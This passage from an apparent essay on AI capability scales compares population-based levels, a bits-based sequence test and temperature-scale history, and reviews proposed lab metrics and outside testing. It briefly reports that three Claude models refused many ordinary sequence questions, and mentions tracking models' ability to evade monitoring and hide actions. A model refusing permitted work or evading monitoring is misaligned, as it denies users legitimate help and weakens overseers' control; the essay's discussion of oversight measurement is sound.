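The intervals between levels are only partly meaningful. On the knowledge dimensions, the levels follow stages of education from primary school to graduate study, and nobody has shown that these steps are equal. On "volume", which rates how long a task would take a competent person, each level above the lowest is roughly ten times as long as the one before. A straight line on that dimension therefore means exponential growth in hours, as it does on a logarithmic plot of the time horizon.

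Among 21 models, the best scores rise in nearly straight lines on most dimensions, with no obvious break in 2024. This is only weak evidence against a speed-up, because the fits allowed only straight lines, each dimension had few record-setting models, and the data did not include Claude.

### Levels tied to the human population

A level means little to someone who hasn't read its rubric. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose to define it by how many people could succeed:

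L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly, and B is a base estimated for each dimension. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one person in a thousand can answer is at level 3.

Nobody has tested the whole world, so the researchers start from published results on school tests such as PISA and TIMSS, an open set of reasoning tests, and a large British health study. They give a language model each question, its answer, a description of the test-takers and their success rate, and the model estimates the success rate for the whole world. If 60% of a group of pupils solved a problem and the model estimates that 30% of the world would, the problem's level is about 0.5.

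They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from a subgroup's. The best version made small errors and mostly kept the questions in order. On the resulting scales, current AI models are further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities. But the check covers only groups that took the tests, so it can't confirm the estimates for people who were never tested, such as adults who never went to school.

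A deeper problem is that the formula measures an ability's rarity rather than its difficulty. About one person in ten million can understand a simple sentence in a language with 800 speakers. That puts the sentence at level 7, although small children who speak the language understand it. The scale also can't measure how far a model is beyond the best human. With a base of 10, level 10 means one person in ten billion, and fewer than ten billion people are alive.

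### Sequences with difficulty in bits

Both methods rely on existing questions, which models will eventually exhaust. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) generates new questions and calculates their difficulty before any leading model has attempted them.

Each question shows the start of a sequence and asks for the next five terms. For example, one sequence begins with Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro, and the rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The generator starts from the rule, so it has the answer even when the rule is very hard to find.

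Difficulty comes from a measure that the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed in 1973. It adds the length of a program to the logarithm of its running time. In this test the programs are hints in English, and a small language model, the reference model, runs them:

difficulty = the smallest value, over all hints that work, of (bits to write the hint + log₂ of tokens used)

A hint counts for more bits when the reference model, given the sequence, assigns it a lower probability. If the model assigns the two words of "chemical elements" probabilities of 1/64 and 1/4, they count for 6 and 2 bits. If it then uses 512 tokens to reach the answer, that adds 9 bits, for a total of 17. Each extra bit doubles the work of a blind search through possible hints.

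Some sequences have more than one reasonable continuation. After a, b, b, c, c, the next letter could be c, if each letter appears one more time than the last, or d, if every letter after a appears twice. So the procedure shows more terms until all rules of similar complexity give the same continuation. It also discards any question that the reference model can't solve with a hint. With the open model Qwen3-14B as the reference, 51 of 151 generated questions remained.

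Across twelve models, success fell as calculated difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. Ten of the models also had an ECI score, and their abilities on the two scales correlated at 0.76. Including running time, the theory's distinctive feature, made almost no difference, since difficulty calculated from the hint alone gave a correlation of −0.78.

The test is far from saturated. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, has a fitted success rate that falls below a third at 190 bits, and the hardest question is at 380 bits, although few questions lie in between.

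Hernández-Orallo describes the bits as a ratio scale, on which "twice the ability" is meaningful. His results for two reference models of the same size allow a rough check of this. In the table, each model's ability is the midpoint between the difficulties at which it succeeds two thirds and one third of the time.

| Model | Ability with Qwen3-14B as reference | Ability with Phi-4 as reference |
|---|---|---|
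| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 bits | 152 bits |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 bits | 78 bits |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 bits | 98 bits |

GPT-5.6 Sol has 1.8 or 1.9 times the ability of Claude Haiku 4.5, depending on the scale, which is encouragingly close. But it has 2.1 times the ability of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on one scale and only 1.5 times on the other, so the order of the two weaker models reverses. Chance could explain some of this, since one set has 51 questions and the other has 38, but the disagreement is still too large for a ratio scale.

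Measuring capability in bits also doesn't settle whether to describe growth as linear or exponential, because steady growth in bits is exponential growth in search effort. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Haiku looks moderate at about 73 bits, but it is a factor of about 10^22 in search effort.

The questions are also limited to sequences, in English and mostly about Western culture. Three Claude models refused so many questions that the study used versions with a fallback. Using new questions prevents models from memorising the answers, but developers could still train them on millions of similar sequences.

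### How the thermometer got its scale

Physicists faced the same circular problem in measuring temperature. To check that mercury expands evenly with temperature, they needed an instrument that already measured temperature. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how they resolved it. Romero and colleagues cite the book for the view that temperature was an invented construct.

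The earliest temperature instruments, around 1600, showed only whether something was getting warmer or cooler, which is an ordinal scale. That was enough for people to start looking for fixed points. They proposed melting butter, blood heat and the cellars of the Paris Observatory before settling on freezing and boiling water. Even boiling water was unreliable, because it can get hotter than its boiling point before it boils. In 1777 a committee of the Royal Society recommended using the steam above the water instead.

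Two fixed points don't determine the scale between them. If mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all read 0 in ice and 100 in steam, then when the mercury one reads 50, the alcohol one reads about 44 and the water one about 26. Near freezing, the water thermometer even puts temperatures in the wrong order, because water contracts as it warms from 0 to 4 degrees.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to choose between types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature, by requiring thermometers of the same type to agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. Lord Kelvin then defined temperature by the heat that an ideal engine takes in and gives out, whatever substance it uses. Physicists used that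 theory to correct the air thermometers that had helped them develop it. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Each stage starts from an imperfect standard and produces a better one, which can then correct the original.

Regnault's test also works for AI. METR's time horizon has had two versions, which should agree on how far apart two models are. GPT-5 was 4.0 doublings ahead of an early GPT-4 on the original tasks, but 5.9 doublings ahead on the tasks of version 1.1, nearly 50% more. The sequence test, discussed above, gave mixed results. Evaluators could apply Regnault's test to the ECI by splitting its benchmarks into two random halves, fitting an index to each, and comparing the intervals between models. This would take little work, and evaluators wouldn't have to agree on what capability is.

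### Why AI may not follow

AI has few good fixed points. Anyone can calibrate a thermometer with boiling water, but the two models that anchor the ECI belong to companies, and once a company withdraws a model, nobody can run it on a new benchmark. A model with public weights would be a better anchor, because anyone could rerun it with the same settings decades later. A random guesser could also serve as an anchor. But anchors at the bottom of a scale are little help in measuring distances at the top, and today's best open model will be near the bottom within a few years.

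The candidate measures also disagree more than thermometers did. Mercury and alcohol differed by about six degrees in the middle of the scale, so a physicist could use either for rough work. AI progress looks linear on the ECI but exponential on the time horizon. Loss and the indices even rank some models differently, such as GPT-4.5 and o3, so no stretching of one scale can make it match the other. Physicists could drop water because the other liquids agreed with each other and not with water. Loss is harder to drop because it may measure pretraining correctly and nothing else.

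Temperature also had independent consequences that helped physicists choose a scale. Two objects in contact reach the same temperature, and gases and engines obey simple laws when temperature is measured on the right scale. Nobody has found a law of that kind for AI capability. Scaling laws come closest, but they relate computation to loss and don't establish how loss relates to capability. If capability turns out to be several abilities, a better theory might produce several scales.

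### Several measures and outside testers

Developers can share better data before such a theory exists. On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published three measurements that it wants other leading developers to adopt: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, gives the company's reasons. If AI leads the research, people may no longer understand the dangers of what it builds. Agents now pass work on to dozens of other agents, which makes oversight harder. Computing power is one of the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify.

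None of the three is a capability scale, so they avoid the question of intervals. They can show that AI is doing more of the work even though its abilities can't be placed on one axis. But each needs definitions, such as what counts as leading a task, and a company that sets its own definitions can change the trend.

In December, Kaplan said he wanted to track three things besides pretraining loss, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026): a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. oaoage adds that Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Kaplan says he wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and for that purpose a model's ability to hide its actions may matter more than its general score.

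In Don't Worry About the Vase a few days earlier, Zvi Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic, Google and other developers to publish their losses. He argued that the numbers didn't need to be comparable across companies at first, because the trend within one family of models matters most. Comparability isn't needed to detect acceleration, but a common limit would require every developer to use the same text, unit and procedure.

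Outside testers could supply these. A tester could measure every company's base models on a private text, in bits per character, and publish the results without the text. It could also run the same tasks with the same tools and keep each company's commercial secrets from its rivals. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would check safety practices, report incidents and monitor the metrics.

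However, access on a company's terms has limits. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations, which helps protect its independence. But METR could examine Anthropic's data only because Anthropic invited it. METR kept the right to say when the company had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material, so readers know where the public evidence is incomplete but can't see what was removed.

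One argument against a single number is that developers would target it, whether it was a limit on loss or a public index. Lorica argues that the ability to monitor models and the share of development work done by AI deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

Using several numbers also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose three independent measures each had a 40% chance of showing a speed-up when there was none. At least one would then give a false alarm 78% of the time. Requiring all three to show a speed-up would cut this to about 6%, but it would miss a change that appears on only one of them, such as the fall in OpenAI's loss. Companies could also publicise whichever number suited them. A combined system would work better if its members agreed in advance which measures count and what happens when the measures conflict.

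### Five candidates against the nine requirements

The marks in the table are judgements based on evidence up to early December 2026. No candidate scale measures capability itself in equal intervals, though three have a clear unit for something related to it.

| Requirement | ECI | Time horizon | Pretraining loss | ADeLe | Sequence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared object | Partly: success across a changing set of benchmarks | Yes: length of tasks with checkable results | Yes: prediction of a given text | Yes: 18 described demands | Yes: finding the rule behind a sequence |
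| Range | Partly: needs a supply of harder benchmarks | Partly: needs ever longer tasks | Mostly: no ceiling in sight, but an unknown floor to the error | Partly: no questions above level 5 | Mostly: reaches 380 bits, with few hard questions |
| Intervals with a meaning | Partly: depends on the assumed score curve | For minutes, not for capability | For prediction error, not for capability | Partly: clearest for volume | For search effort, given one reference model |
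| Fixed reference points | Partly: two company-owned models | Partly: human times, often estimates | Partly: fixed text, but private | Yes: written rubrics | Yes: a frozen open model, though the choice matters |
| Same relative difficulty for all kinds of model | Assumed | Doubtful: the tasks are uneven | No: misses gains from reinforcement learning | Partly: separates the demands | Little tested |
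| Stated uncertainty | Yes | Partly: treats human times as exact | Weak: OpenAI's sample is small | Weak for the strongest models | Weak: 51 questions |
| Agreement with outside results | Good on order, untested on intervals | Partly: far above results on real work | Partly: wrong order for GPT-4.5 and o3 | Good: predicts success on new benchmarks | Fair: 0.76 with the ECI |
| Resistance to gaming | Weak: inherits leaks and tuning | Partly: private tasks and reviewed attempts | Weak under a limit | Weak: uses public questions | Partly: new questions, but easy to practise |
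| Comparability across developers | Yes | Yes | No: each uses its own text | Yes, but Claude is missing so far | Mostly: some Claude models needed a fallback |
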